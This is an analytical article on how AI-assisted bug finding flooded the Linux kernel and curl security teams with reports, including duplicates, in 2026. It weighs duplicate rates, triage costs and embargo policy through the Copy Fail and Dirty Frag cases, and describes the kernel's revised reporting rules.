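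The curl project, which makes a widely used program and library for transferring data, publishes more detail. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), its lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Between 15 and 16 percent turned out to be vulnerabilities. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and Stenberg mentioned "very detailed duplicates" among them. He also ran an informal poll in which people from more than two dozen projects, including the kernel, said they were seeing the same trends. By late May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

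Stenberg did not publish a duplicate rate, but other figures set a rough upper limit. In November, he wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43 percent of reports earlier in the year described an ordinary bug. Subtracting those and the confirmed vulnerabilities leaves about 40 percent for false reports, duplicates and everything else. Duplicates could therefore be at most about 40 percent of reports, unless curl counted some as vulnerabilities or ordinary bugs.

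curl has about 185,000 lines of code and the kernel has some 37 million, so one report a day for curl is 20 to 40 times as many reports per line as the kernel receives. People examining curl should therefore often find the same bugs, though a small and heavily tested program may have fewer easy bugs left.

curl's maintainers created an accidental test in July 2026, when they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest. At the end of the break, Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, wrote that many reports might now arrive at once, and that the risk of duplicates among them should be "significantly higher than usual". If several people had found the same bugs during July and waited, the copies should have reached curl in August. Yet Stenberg's weekly message of 14 August 2026 described the rate of reports as "rather low".

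This counts slightly against the idea that many people were holding the same findings, but there are other explanations. People who had to wait may have lost interest or moved to another project, and Stenberg noted that other security teams he belonged to had seen no real slowdown. The quiet period had also ended by October, when he was again describing an "avalanche" of reports and curl moved all but the most serious ones to its public issue tracker.

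In early November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, treated 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. Stenberg guessed that other people would probably have found and reported the same problems separately if curl had not joined the service. That guess is harder to test now because he posted all 45 findings publicly, so anyone who finds one can see that curl already knows about it.

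### A company that saw no duplicates

ROI AI, a company that reports bugs it finds with LLMs, disputed that duplicates are common, telling the oss-security list on 20 May that it had seen "little evidence" of them. It had sent "a dozen or so" reports to one major project, and nobody there had called any of them invalid or duplicate. On 24 May, it named the project as OpenStack, which makes software for running cloud services, and said people were "overclaiming" duplicates.

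A dozen reports are too few to show this. If 10 percent of reports were duplicates, 12 independent reports would include no duplicates about 28 percent of the time. If 20 percent were duplicates, 12 reports would include none about 7 percent of the time. ROI AI's experience is therefore quite compatible with the lower end of the kernel estimate and only modest evidence against the upper end. It is also not direct evidence about the kernel, which may attract far more people with AI tools than OpenStack does.

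The lack of complaints may mean only that OpenStack's team had not finished checking. Jeremy Stanley, who helps lead that team, had written in April that its processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of reports. ROI AI was also poorly placed to see duplicates. The first person to report a bug may never hear that three others reported it later, whereas the team that receives the reports sees all four.

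ROI AI also argued that duplicates are a good signal of what to fix first. This is reasonable, since a bug that two people have reported is probably easy to find, and attackers are more likely to find it too. The signal is less useful to kernel developers when the second report arrives after they have prepared a fix.

In a reply to ROI AI, Bachmeyer pointed out that nobody can know who else has used the same tool and kept the results to themselves. Duplicate reports come only from people who choose to report what they find, so Tarreau's count of one duplicate a day is a minimum for how often people were finding the same kernel bugs that week. The true number could be much higher.

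## What duplicate reports cost the people on the list

In early May 2026, roughly 10 to 20 percent of reports to the security list repeated an earlier one. The burden on the team depends on how much work each duplicate takes and whether the team has any time to spare.

### One duplicate, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a network driver releases memory while another part of the driver is still using it. On Monday, someone reports that a local user can crash the machine by closing a connection at the wrong moment. On Wednesday, someone else reports that an attacker could take over the machine through a flaw in the function that releases the memory. Both reports are right and one fix would resolve them, but they name different functions and describe different consequences.

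A member of the security team has to work out which code Wednesday's report concerns, because the script that looks up maintainers needs a file name. In the documentation patches of May 2026, Tarreau complained that AI reports are often so long that the affected files, the versions and the impact are hard to find. Most also contain Markdown, formatting marks such as asterisks and hash signs, which clutter a plain-text email and get lost when somebody forwards it.

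The team member then runs the script, forwards the report to the maintainers and replies to the reporter, copying the maintainers. In a 2 April patch, Tarreau estimated that 80 percent of the security team's work was locating the code and forwarding reports, and called this "a huge and unneeded overhead".

Somebody also has to notice that the bug has already been reported to the list. The team member may remember Monday's report. If not, the driver's maintainer probably will, because they have already started on the fix. One person has to understand both reports well enough to see that they share a cause. If a fix exists, that person can test Wednesday's reproducer on a patched kernel. If the reproducer no longer works, the reports probably describe the same bug.

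Finally, someone answers the second reporter. A link to the fix is enough if it is public, but while the bug is still private there is nothing to link to, so the reporter has to take the team's word that someone else reported it first.

The kernel would have received the same fix without the duplicate report, perhaps slightly sooner, because the duplicate interrupts the people preparing the fix. A duplicate occasionally helps, for instance if it has a better reproducer or shows that the bug affects more versions, but somebody has to read it to find out.

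### Why a correct duplicate can take longer than a false report

"It was kind of funny. It didn't really worry us," Kroah-Hartman said of the earlier wave of worthless AI reports in The Register's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*. According to the article, the kernel has many maintainers to share the load, whereas the curl project stopped paying bug rewards because of such reports. Kroah-Hartman said the reports had since begun to describe real bugs.

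A reader can reject an obviously false report at the first false claim, such as a reference to a function that does not exist. A correct duplicate contains no such error, so the reader has to finish it and then search for the earlier report. Even if the search finds nothing, the report could still be a duplicate, since the first reporter may have described the bug differently.

Mistakes about duplicates also do more harm. Neighbouring functions often contain similar errors, and a developer who takes a new bug for an old one may leave it in the kernel. But this comparison only applies to false reports that are plainly wrong. A subtle false report may take the longest to handle, because a developer has to understand the code thoroughly to show that nothing is wrong with it.

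The burden also falls on maintainers outside the security team. On 8 May, Tarreau worried that for maintainers who had never received a security report, "an intimidating one written by an LLM can be really painful". In the May patches, Tarreau also wrote that overloaded maintainers sometimes have to ignore poor-quality AI reports. Some of those reports may describe real bugs.

### How the private list adds to the work

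On a public bug tracker, people who find a bug can search for an earlier report, see that the developers already know about it, and avoid filing another. They cannot search the security list, so if five people find the same bug, the team may have to answer five emails.

Tarreau observed that most reporters thought they had done something exceptional. Privacy also helps to explain this, because an outsider cannot tell a bug that nobody has found from one that three people have reported privately. A careful reporter who searches the public archives and finds nothing can reasonably conclude that the bug is new and write an urgent, detailed report.

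Publishing reports would prevent some duplicates, but people would still find the same bugs. It would help in the invented case, where the second reporter had two days to find the first report. It would help little when two people report the same bug on the same afternoon, and not at all when reporters never search.

Handling any report privately, duplicate or not, has other drawbacks. Torvalds argued on 6 May, in a message that Tarreau quoted, that keeping bugs out of public view "only makes them harder to deal with". Tarreau gives two reasons in his patches. A small closed group may overlook legitimate uses of the code, and it can test a fix on fewer systems.

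ROI AI, the company that doubted duplicates were common, disagreed on oss-security, arguing that private reports let developers work "more on their timeline", while public ones add time pressure and help attackers. But kernel developers make little use of any extra time. Maintainers give forwarded reports top priority and usually merge a fix within days. When reports are private, developers also receive more messages about each bug.

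### Other demands on the team

The developers also describe problems other than duplicates, and most of those would remain even if every report concerned a different bug.

| Problem | How common it is, according to the developers | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter has not looked up the maintainer | About 90% of reports in spring 2026 | Finding the maintainer and forwarding the report |
| Ordinary bug labelled as a security bug | Most reports | Explaining why it does not qualify |
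| Bug already fixed | "A significant part" of reports | Finding the fix and pointing to it |
| Patch missing or in the wrong format | "A significant part" of the team's effort | Asking the reporter for one |
| Report too long | Typical of AI reports | Searching for the key facts, or asking for a shorter version |
| Parallel discovery | About one duplicate a day in early May | Recognising the earlier report and replying |

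These problems overlap, and a single email can have nearly all of them. The 90 percent figure comes from Tarreau's cover letter to the April patches, in which he said he hoped the team would no longer have to look up maintainers' addresses for so many reports.

The table suggests that duplicates were not the team's largest problem. If 10 to 20 percent of reports were duplicates and each took an average amount of work, eliminating them would have saved 10 to 20 percent of the team's time. If every reporter had written to the right maintainers, the team could have saved most of the 80 percent that Tarreau attributed to forwarding. Torvalds complained about forwarding and duplication together, but forwarding mostly had a different cause.

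Reporters were not entirely to blame for it. Until Tarreau's April patches, the documentation directed people to report security bugs to the security team, and its reporting guide did not explain how to find the maintainers. The April version instructed reporters to write to the maintainers but still copy the team on every report. Tarreau relaxed the copying requirement in May. He wrote that the team spent much of its effort "begging reporters for patch proposals", and that most reporters were willing to supply a patch but had not known it would help.

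Developers also spend time on ordinary bugs labelled as security bugs, because they have to explain the kernel's threat model, which states what the kernel promises to protect against. Kroah-Hartman complained on 8 May of having to write "over and over" that the kernel trusts the hardware once a driver is attached to it. A bug that only a malicious device could trigger after that point is therefore not a security bug. Tarreau joked that Kroah-Hartman needed a keyboard macro to post a link to the explanation. Most reports reaching the list were still ordinary bugs, according to the guide as revised in November, which is described in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

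Some of the mislabelling may be deliberate. In a comment on LWN in March, the reader hailfinger called presenting bugs as security bugs an "old method" of getting attention. But AI tools can also produce such reports because they examine code that hardly anyone runs. On 27 November, Kroah-Hartman asked Torvalds to remove a driver called vme_user, in a request reproduced on OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026). He said the driver had no users left, but LLMs kept looking for "security bugs" in it and were wasting everyone's time. The driver was in the kernel's staging area, which holds code that does not yet meet the kernel's normal standards, and the threat model does not treat bugs there as security bugs.

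### How a backlog grows

Even a fairly small amount of extra work can cause serious delays when a team is already close to its limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can handle 35 reports a week and receives 33, each about a different bug. If seven duplicates a week start to arrive as well, the total rises to 40 and the team falls behind by five reports every week.

| Time since the duplicates began | Reports waiting | Delay before the team reads a new report |
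|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 20 | 4 days |
| 10 weeks | 50 | 10 days |
| 20 weeks | 100 | 20 days |

Seven extra reports of any other kind would have the same effect, but delay also leads to more duplicates, because people have more time to find a bug that stays in the code longer. Suppose that someone reports each unfixed bug again on one day in twenty, on average. A bug that takes four days to fix then gets 0.2 duplicates, but if its report first sits unread for ten days, it gets 0.7. With 33 new bugs a week, that raises the number of duplicates from about seven a week to 23. The backlog would therefore grow faster than the table shows.

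Reports also arrive unevenly. In the message Willison quoted, Tarreau named Fridays and Tuesdays as the worst days. A team that could handle the weekly average can still fall behind on those days, because it cannot use Monday's spare time on reports that arrive on Tuesday.

The kernel's team brought in more maintainers to handle the load. In the example, raising the team's capacity to 40 reports a week after ten weeks would stop the backlog from growing but leave 50 reports waiting. At 45 a week, the team would need another ten weeks to clear them if the number of duplicates stayed the same.

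New helpers are hard to find because they must be trusted with unfixed bugs and usually have other work. Kroah-Hartman himself is responsible for the stable releases and maintains several parts of the kernel. According to his biography for a July conference, on the Kroah-Hartman keynote page, he also looks after other code he "wishes he could forget about", but LLM-generated reports keep him from forgetting it.

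In November, Torvalds suggested that the worst of a related surge in AI-prompted patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The pressure on the security list may also have eased somewhat by the autumn, but patches go through a different process, so his comment does not show that the list was receiving fewer reports.

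### Whether duplicates are useful

ROI AI's argument that duplicates are a good signal for prioritization has some mathematical support. In the earlier invented example, 100 people searched code with 100 easy bugs and 900 hard ones. About 25 percent of the bugs that exactly one person reported were easy to find, compared with about 93 percent of those that two or more people reported.

The signal is of limited use on the kernel's list, however. Maintainers already treat forwarded reports as urgent, so a second report can hardly raise a bug's priority. The team also has to read the second report and match it with the first before it can use the signal, and that is most of the work the developers complain about. If the team had a long backlog, the order in which it handled reports would matter more, but it would still have to find the duplicates in the unread mail.

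The number of duplicate reports also doesn't show how much harm a bug could do. Many people could report the same bug in a driver like vme_user, even though fixing it would protect almost nobody.

Once the developers have understood a report, a duplicate adds little protection and takes time away from bugs they have not yet looked at. A second report can help if the first got lost, or if a maintainer ignored it because it was badly written. Several reports of a serious bug are also better than none. The security team accepts this in principle, writing in its guide that it "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability".

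### Whether software could match duplicates

One GamingOnLinux reader, commenting beneath Torvalds's message, half-jokingly made the obvious suggestion of using AI to sort the reports. Another wanted software that would detect duplicates and publish them automatically. On oss-security, ROI AI called filtering security reports with AI agents "both trivial and extremely effective", but gave no results to support this.

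The closest thing to an answer from the kernel's developers came on 8 May, when Joshua Peisach asked on the kernel mailing list whether there was a way to filter LLM emails. Tarreau replied "No" and described how many reports were arriving. Peisach was asking about filtering out all AI reports, which would now discard many real bugs. Matching reports with each other is a different task, and the number of reports is more a reason to automate it than a reason not to.

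Researchers have made progress on a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it crashes. Wu, in a report from Northwestern University, proposes methods for removing duplicates from large volumes of fuzzer reports with high accuracy. Fuzzer reports are easier to compare because a fuzzer records each crash in a standard form. People write reports to the security list in prose, and two people may describe the same bug in different terms.

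The reproducers offer a more promising way to match reports. Software could run each new reproducer on a kernel with the fixes already in preparation, and alert the team if a fix stops the reproducer from working. This would automate the check from the invented case. It would not work for bugs that have no fix yet or that need rare hardware, and the team would have to run the reproducers on an isolated machine.

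Accuracy matters because a false match could hide a real bug. In his 2026 slides, Kroah-Hartman wrote that even the "best" models are wrong a quarter of the time. That figure can illustrate the risk, although he was not referring to matching reports. Suppose that 15 of 100 reports are duplicates and that a tool judges each report correctly three times in four. It would flag about 11 of the duplicates, but also about 21 of the 85 new reports, so roughly two thirds of the reports it flagged would be new. Such a tool could not safely reject reports on its own. A more accurate tool could still save time by showing a developer which earlier report to compare.

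Confidentiality limits which AI tools people can use on reports, but it doesn't rule out all of them. The Linux kernel documentation discourages Markdown partly because readers might open it in an online viewer, which it describes as unacceptable for a confidential report. The same objection would apply to sending the report to a commercial AI service. In his slides, Kroah-Hartman tells people never to upload non-public information and recommends running models locally instead, as Tarreau already does to search for bugs.

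Even with a good matching tool, the team would still receive every report and have to forward the new ones. Reporters could check for duplicates themselves before sending anything, but only if earlier reports were on a public list. Tarreau noticed that AI tools seem to read the kernel's documentation and mostly follow its instructions, so a reporter's tool might well search that list if the documentation told it to.

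## Whether a bug found with AI is still a secret

Torvalds did not object to the private list only because it wasted time. He also thought that bugs found with AI left it no secret to protect. He made this argument on 6 May 2026, in a message that Tarreau quoted in reply. With the implied steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Someone finds a kernel bug with more or less standard AI tools.
2. Many other people have the same tools, so they can find the bug too.
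3. Some of them have therefore probably found it already, and they may include attackers.
4. The bug is therefore not secret.
5. Secrecy is the only reason to handle a bug on a private list.
6. Reports of bugs found with AI therefore belong on public lists.

Torvalds left out the reasoning about other people and wrote only that such a bug is "pretty much by definition" not secret. "Secret" can mean that others cannot find the bug or that they do not know about it. A bug that an ordinary tool can find is not secret in the first sense. But an embargo protects users as long as attackers do not know about the bug, and we cannot determine by definition whether they do.

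Several developers had reached the same conclusion or soon did. Bachmeyer wrote on oss-security on 28 April that people should consider such vulnerabilities "already publicly known". When Torvalds asked why these bugs should be on the security list, Kroah-Hartman answered on 8 May, "I don't think we should anymore." Later that month, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed out that the developers of three DNS servers seemed to agree with the kernel developers.

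### Whether the tool or its user found the bug

Torvalds limited his argument to ordinary tools, excluding "magical special hardware and nation-state level efforts". Tarreau thought the claim "only 99.9% true" and made another exception for cases where a person uses an ordinary tool but puts so much work into guiding it that "the user helped the LLM and not the opposite".

Tarreau suggested letting reporters use the security list if they were "fairly confident" that nobody else had repeated their work. He doubted this would help, because most reporters already thought they had done something exceptional, "or they all do the same exceptional thing". He still wanted to add an exception to the rule but did not know how to phrase it. The rule he drafted two days later had no exception.

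Taken literally, 99.9 percent means that one find in 1,000 is exceptional. If half of the other 999 reporters also believed their find was exceptional, about 500 people would use the exception and only one would be right.

Repeating the search would be a better guide than the reporter's confidence. The reporter could open a new session, make a plain request without hints, and see whether the tool finds the bug again. If it does, the bug is probably easy to find. A failure would mean much less, because the tool can miss even a fairly easy bug in many runs in a row.

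Copy Fail shows how hard it is to tell whether a bug found with AI is still a secret. Theori's tool, Xint Code, found this kernel bug after only about an hour of scanning. But Theori credits its researcher Taeyang Lee with the initial insight, according to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026). The flaw was nine years old by then, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* notes, so the insight was probably not obvious. Still, anyone who had it could have repeated the search with little effort.

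That hour of scanning also weakens an objection Stanley relayed from colleagues, that LLM services are too slow and expensive for others to repeat a discovery easily. Tarreau argued on oss-security that larger models only find bugs faster, and that speed matters to defenders but not to attackers. Defenders have to find a bug before anyone misuses it, while an attacker can leave a small model running until it finds one.

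### What duplicates reveal about other finders

Even if other people can find a bug, they may not have done so, and those who have may not be attackers. Duplicate reports are strong evidence that other people can find a bug, weaker evidence that someone else has found a particular one, and only indirect evidence about whether attackers have.

A single AI discovery suggests that others can find the bug too. Tarreau called it "just a proof that this issue CAN BE FOUND by an LLM". An independent duplicate report removes most of the doubt, because a second person has found the bug.

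When a bug has an independent duplicate, someone else has certainly found it. For other bugs, the duplicate rate gives a rough estimate of how likely that is. In early May, more than one person reported perhaps 11 to 25 percent of the bugs that reached the security list, so at least three quarters had only one reporter. Other people must have found some of those bugs too, but kept quiet or hadn't yet reported them when a fix arrived. Still, the count does not show that most bugs found with AI are already known to several people.

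Attackers do not report what they find, so the developers must infer what attackers know. Bachmeyer argued that a second finder who is honest will send a duplicate report, but a malicious one will attack while the developers are "carefully maintaining an embargo". Bachmeyer saw no way to know who else had used the same tool, and so considered it safest to act as if the bug were public. On 8 May, Tarreau guessed that criminals were probably already using such bugs and might have been for weeks or months, but he gave no evidence.

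The invented example of 100 people searching code with 100 easy bugs and 900 hard ones can show how much a duplicate reveals. Suppose some attackers also search the code, with the same tools and chances of success, and keep their findings secret. The table gives the chance that at least one of them has found a particular bug.

| Number of attackers searching | If one person reported the bug | If two or more people reported it |
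|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 9% |
| 50 | 20% | 60% |

A duplicate report makes it about three times as likely that an attacker has the bug, because the bug is probably easy to find. The number of attackers matters even more in this example, but it can't be estimated from duplicates, because the security list would receive the same reports whether five attackers were searching or fifty.

### Peisach's objection

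On 8 May, Joshua Peisach accepted that anyone could find these bugs but objected that this is true of every bug in open source code. If being findable made a bug public, bugs found without AI would be public too. Peisach argued that until somebody publishes the details, perhaps nobody knows about the bug, or "relatively few people" do, and that an announcement brings it to a much broader audience.

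Peisach cited Dirty Frag as an example, which Hyunwoo Kim had published the day before. Its two bugs had their own GitHub page and web domain before users had a complete fix. Peisach also asked whether the new policy could be temporary, since code has only a finite number of bugs.

Tarreau replied that people no longer needed a public announcement to find such a bug. He added "please trust us" and mentioned the daily duplicates and the trial with a local model. Peisach had called a bug in the kernel a needle in a haystack, and Tarreau answered that this had not been true for at least a month. As for making the policy temporary, he said that the team regularly revises the documentation anyway.

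This reasonably answers the comparison with other open source bugs. Although both can be found, many more people are likely to find a bug that a local model finds without a hint than one that may take an expert weeks. However, Tarreau's evidence does not show that publicizing a bug is harmless when only a few people know about it.

Tarreau relied on keeping reproducers private to deal with that problem. He thought this would slow down "script kiddies", who run attack programs written by others and, in his view, do the most damage. Kroah-Hartman also wanted general descriptions of bugs to go to public lists, but not full reproducers.

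Their compromise makes sense only if these bugs are still partly secret. Withholding the reproducer would protect nobody if every attacker already knew how to exploit the bug, but it helps if some skilled attackers know about the bug and many less skilled ones do not.

ROI AI accepted part of this compromise. It thought developers could reasonably work on a fix in public without giving sensitive details, but it called publishing the reports themselves "careless". The company says it uses LLMs to collect security information that engineers reveal in bug reports, code reviews and comments on changes. Attackers could do the same, so even a report without a reproducer can help them.

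ROI AI later said it would not have reported one serious bug to OpenStack if it had known the project would make the report public. The company is only one reporter and has a commercial interest in the matter. But if others feel the same way, public reporting could prevent developers from hearing about some bugs.

### When publishing a report protects users

Torvalds claimed that the only reason to use a security list is that a bug is not public. Yet a private list can be useful even when some attackers know about the bug, because it may keep others from learning about it before a fix is ready. Publishing the bug reduces the danger if it speeds up the fix enough to outweigh the help it gives attackers.

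Suppose that developers need ten days to fix a bug in private but only five in public. Let q be the chance that an attacker already has the bug. If no attacker has it, let r be the chance that one learns about it from the public report on the first day. The expected number of days on which an attacker can use the bug before the fix is

10q in private, and 5(q + (1 − q)r) in public

The next table uses the four chances from the earlier one. It assumes that a report with full details always informs an attacker (r = 1), while a brief report does so one time in ten (r = 0.1).

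| Chance that an attacker already has the bug | Private report | Public report with full details | Brief public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 days | 5.0 days | 0.6 days |
| 9% | 0.9 days | 5.0 days | 0.9 days |
| 20% | 2.0 days | 5.0 days | 1.4 days |
| 60% | 6.0 days | 5.0 days | 3.2 days |

Publishing full details is better only in the last row, where an attacker probably has the bug already. A brief report is better whenever the chance that an attacker has it is above about 9 percent. These invented numbers support the developers' plan to withhold reproducers, but they also show why the number of attackers searching matters.

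If fixing a bug in public took as long as fixing it in private, publishing would never reduce the number of dangerous days in this example, even if an attacker definitely knew about the bug. Publishing could still help in ways the example leaves out. Users who know about a bug can sometimes switch off the affected part of the kernel until they get a fix, and developers save the effort of keeping the report secret.

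The people who wanted fewer embargoes thought openness would save time. Bachmeyer wrote that the burden of an embargo can delay the patch. Stanley, whose projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, said that handling so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks, and that a public report would let more of the community help. Tarreau wrote that embargoes "now play against security" because users remain at risk from anyone who finds the same bug. None of them gave figures for the time saved.

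Maintainers can end embargoes without publishing reports. Tarreau described removing unneeded details from commit messages, then merging the fix and issuing a release. This gets the fix to users quickly without drawing attention to the bug, though anyone can still study the changed code.

### Projects that need more time

Dahlman doubted that dropping embargoes would speed up fixes. In April, Dahlman argued that AI had made bugs much easier to find and report, but had not made them equally easy to fix. Models had become much better at writing working code, yet even in simple tests their code was both correct and secure only about half the time. Ending an embargo would not reduce the work, and the interruptions would slow developers down further. Dahlman wanted to save such interruptions for real emergencies.

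Kroah-Hartman was more optimistic about AI-written fixes, saying LLM tools can provide them "very easily". But Brian May warned on oss-security that simple, good-looking patches can hide serious security problems, citing a change Debian made to the OpenSSL encryption library in 2006. Developers therefore have to review and test a patch carefully even if a model writes it in minutes.

These concerns are probably less serious for the kernel than for many other projects. Its maintainers already treat private reports as urgent, so a public report may not interrupt them much more than a private one.

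Lucas Holt, who works on the free operating system MidnightBSD, expected people to scan small projects less than big, well-known ones. Holt wrote that another person could find a bug with an LLM, "but that doesn't mean they are actually looking". Holt gave the example of a hobby maintainer who learns of a published vulnerability during the workday and cannot fix it until the evening. Holt did not expect a 90-day embargo but thought a few days would be nice, and that anyone who publishes a bug should at least include a possible patch.

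Someone who finds a bug is much more likely to share the discovery when many people are searching. If each person has a 2 percent chance of finding the bug, the chance that at least one other person also finds it is 86 percent with 100 searchers and 4 percent with three. Stanley agreed with Holt's points and explained that the original question was about large projects that were receiving many reports.

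Torvalds proposed his rule only for the kernel, so Holt's objection does not defeat it. The objection does count against the idea that a bug found with AI is public by definition. The same model with the same prompt could find one bug that dozens of people already know about and another in a program nobody else is examining.

### Copy Fail

Copy Fail shows that a fix in the kernel does not protect most users straight away. According to Borecraft, Theori reported the bug to the kernel's security team on 23 March, and the fix entered the mainline on 1 April. Theori published the bug and a program demonstrating it on 29 April, when the fix had been in public code for four weeks.

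Distributions still had to add the fix to the older kernels they maintain, and some were not ready. Wright's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) Patches Released* (2026) announced that AlmaLinux, a free distribution closely related to Red Hat's, began sending its patched kernels to the regular update servers on 1 May. By then, the demonstration program had been publicly available for two days.

Handling the report in private gave the kernel developers time to prepare a fix before the announcement, but it did not ensure that distributions were ready. A public report on 23 March could have warned distributions five weeks before Theori's announcement, but it would also have warned attackers nine days before the fix existed.

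### Dirty Frag

Two people independently reported one of the Dirty Frag bugs on the same day, and an embargo then failed. This resembles the case Torvalds had in mind, except that the second reporter did not break the embargo. The timeline below draws on the developers' messages and on a timeline that Laovakul and Pawanawiwat compiled from public records for their paper *Dirty Frag*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
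|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim reports two bugs to the security list and posts patches on the public networking list |
| 30 April | Kuan-Ting Chen reports one of the bugs to the security list, nine hours after Kim |
| 4 May | Chen posts another patch for that bug on the public networking list |
| 5 May | The maintainer Steffen Klassert accepts Chen's patch |
| 7 May | Kim informs distributions under an embargo; _SiCk publishes an attack program; Kim publishes both bugs |
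| 8 May | New stable kernels contain a fix for one bug but not for the other |

Chen had not known about Kim's report or patch and had sent the security list a separate reproducer and analysis, according to Chen's message in the patch discussion (Chen 2026, *xfrm*). Klassert confirmed there that the two reports were independent.

A week later, Kim sent the details to the distributions' private list, with the embargo set to end on 12 May. Kim's timeline, quoted in f33dm3bits's Linux.org forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, includes an agreement to publish everything if a third party released an attack program first. A third party did so the same day. Kim published the details after the distribution maintainers agreed, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*.

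Some people suspected a leak, while iTnews blamed parallel discovery in its headline, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. _SiCk gave a different explanation in a message to oss-security. According to the message, _SiCk worked from the public fix, had no contact with anyone bound by the embargo, and did not know about the 12 May date. _SiCk also told iTnews that no AI was involved in the discovery. The oss-security message covers "at least one" of the programs then in circulation, so it does not rule out a leak by somebody else.

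Sam James (2026) thanked _SiCk in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* for correcting the record and said the case showed how quickly people now work out attack programs from fixes.

Chen's discovery contributed indirectly, because _SiCk worked from the fix Chen wrote. But it may not have changed the outcome, because Kim's patches had been public for a week and someone could have recognised the bugs from those instead.

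It is also unclear whether AI contributed to either discovery. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), Jeff Kaufman cites the nine-hour gap as a sign that embargoes cannot last when so many AI-assisted groups are searching. But neither Kim nor Chen mentioned using AI when they discussed the patch. Their reports came within about a day of Copy Fail's publication, which had prompted Kim's search and may have prompted Chen's. If it prompted both, it could explain the nine-hour gap without AI.

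A later find related to Dirty Frag shows why developers should be careful about counting rediscoveries. On 15 May, a group called V12 published another attack program. Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel*, suspected that V12 had drawn on a public message by another researcher, Sultan Alsawaf, which already contained an exploit. Solar Designer asked V12 but got no reply. If the suspicion is right, V12's find is weak evidence of how easily people discover such bugs independently.

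Dirty Frag therefore gives only limited support to Torvalds's claim that AI discovery makes a bug public. It better supports a different argument for his conclusion. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat point out that kernel fixes go through public review, and that the patches identified the vulnerable functions a week before distributions received a warning. By 7 May, the embargo could still keep Kim's attack program and full explanation private, but not the bugs themselves.

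AI can make such fixes easier to spot. Kaufman showed three models the fix that _SiCk had used and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three answers were yes. When he showed them only the changed code, without the description, Gemini's answer was a confident yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes, and Claude's was probably no. He ran each test once and did not try ordinary changes for comparison, so the tests do not measure how many false alarms an attacker would have to check. Kaufman favours very short embargoes that become shorter over time.

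The early publication left distributions with little time. Red Hat had no patch, so AlmaLinux (2026) built its own kernels from the public fix for one of the bugs. On 8 May, Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in *Dirty Frag* that no released kernel yet contained a fix for the other. The bugs also had no CVE numbers at first, so automated systems that rely on those numbers could not alert administrators (Tok, 2026, *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*).

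If Kim had reported the bugs publicly at the end of April, distributions would have had a week to prepare instead of less than a day. Chen might also have seen the report before sending another. Attackers would have had the same week, and a clear description would have made their work easier, but they could already read the patches.

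## How the kernel changed its reporting rules, and with what effect

Tarreau began rewriting the kernel's reporting rules five weeks before Dirty Frag became public. On 2 April 2026, he sent Kroah-Hartman three documentation patches that explained how to find the right maintainers and listed what every report must contain. In the patches, he also asked reporters for a working email address and a separate message for each bug. These first changes had little to do with secrecy. Tarreau wanted them on the public page quickly so that the team could answer an incomplete report with a link.

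On 26 April, Tarreau posted a second set of patches covering when to copy the security team, which bugs don't need private handling, and what an AI-assisted report must contain. In a 3 May revision, he moved the threat model into its own document at Kroah-Hartman's suggestion.

The rule that bugs found with AI are public came last. Torvalds argued for it on 6 May, and two days later Tarreau drafted a paragraph for Kroah-Hartman, who approved it the next morning. Tarreau replied that the split between public and private handling was becoming "complicated", but he did not want to delay rules that could already help. The third version went out later that morning, and in its list of changes Tarreau attributed the new rule to "Linus and Greg".

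Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the patches on 12 May, and Torvalds pointed readers to them in the 7.1-rc4 announcement five days later. The process had taken eleven days from Torvalds's argument. The developers knew that the new text still had a flaw. Tarreau told Corbet that the guidance on whether to report bugs publicly or privately was spread over too many sections and needed one of its own.

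### What the May rules require

Anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", even if they have good reasons to think it is not. They send the report to a public list and mention that they have a reproducer, but don't include it. A maintainer who needs the reproducer can ask for it privately.

Tarreau combined this with other requirements, most of which address complaints the security team had made that spring. The table also includes the April rule about checking recent code.

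| Rule | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a bug found with AI as public | Reporters cannot see each other's reports | Does not help if people report on the same day or never search |
| Check a recent version of the code | Reports of bugs that are already fixed | Misses fixes that are still under review |
| Copy the security team only on early reports, requests for help, or messages to one or two people | Unneeded mail to the team | New reporters still write to the team |
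| Consult the threat model | Ordinary bugs labelled as security bugs | Depends on the reporter's judgement |
| Write short plain text with the main facts first | Reports that are hard to read and forward | Does not reduce the number of reports |
| Test a reproducer | False reports | Some real bugs are hard to reproduce |
| Propose and test a fix | Developers having to ask for patches | Two people can fix the same bug |

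The rules on public reporting and recent code are the most likely to prevent duplicates. The others mainly reduce the work each report causes.

A public report makes duplicates easier to answer even when it does not prevent them, because a maintainer can link to the earlier discussion.

The rule on copying the security team makes later figures harder to interpret. An experienced reporter who writes to three or more maintainers no longer has to copy the security list, so the team may never see duplicates among those reports. If the list received fewer duplicates after May, part of the drop may come from duplicates that were sent only to maintainers.

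Tarreau also asked reporters to use common sense about obscure code. If nobody has changed a file for more than a year and only one person maintains it, the code probably has very few users, and an unimportant bug there is not worth the maintainer's time. This is a rough test, since people may also leave a file alone because it works well.

### The threat model

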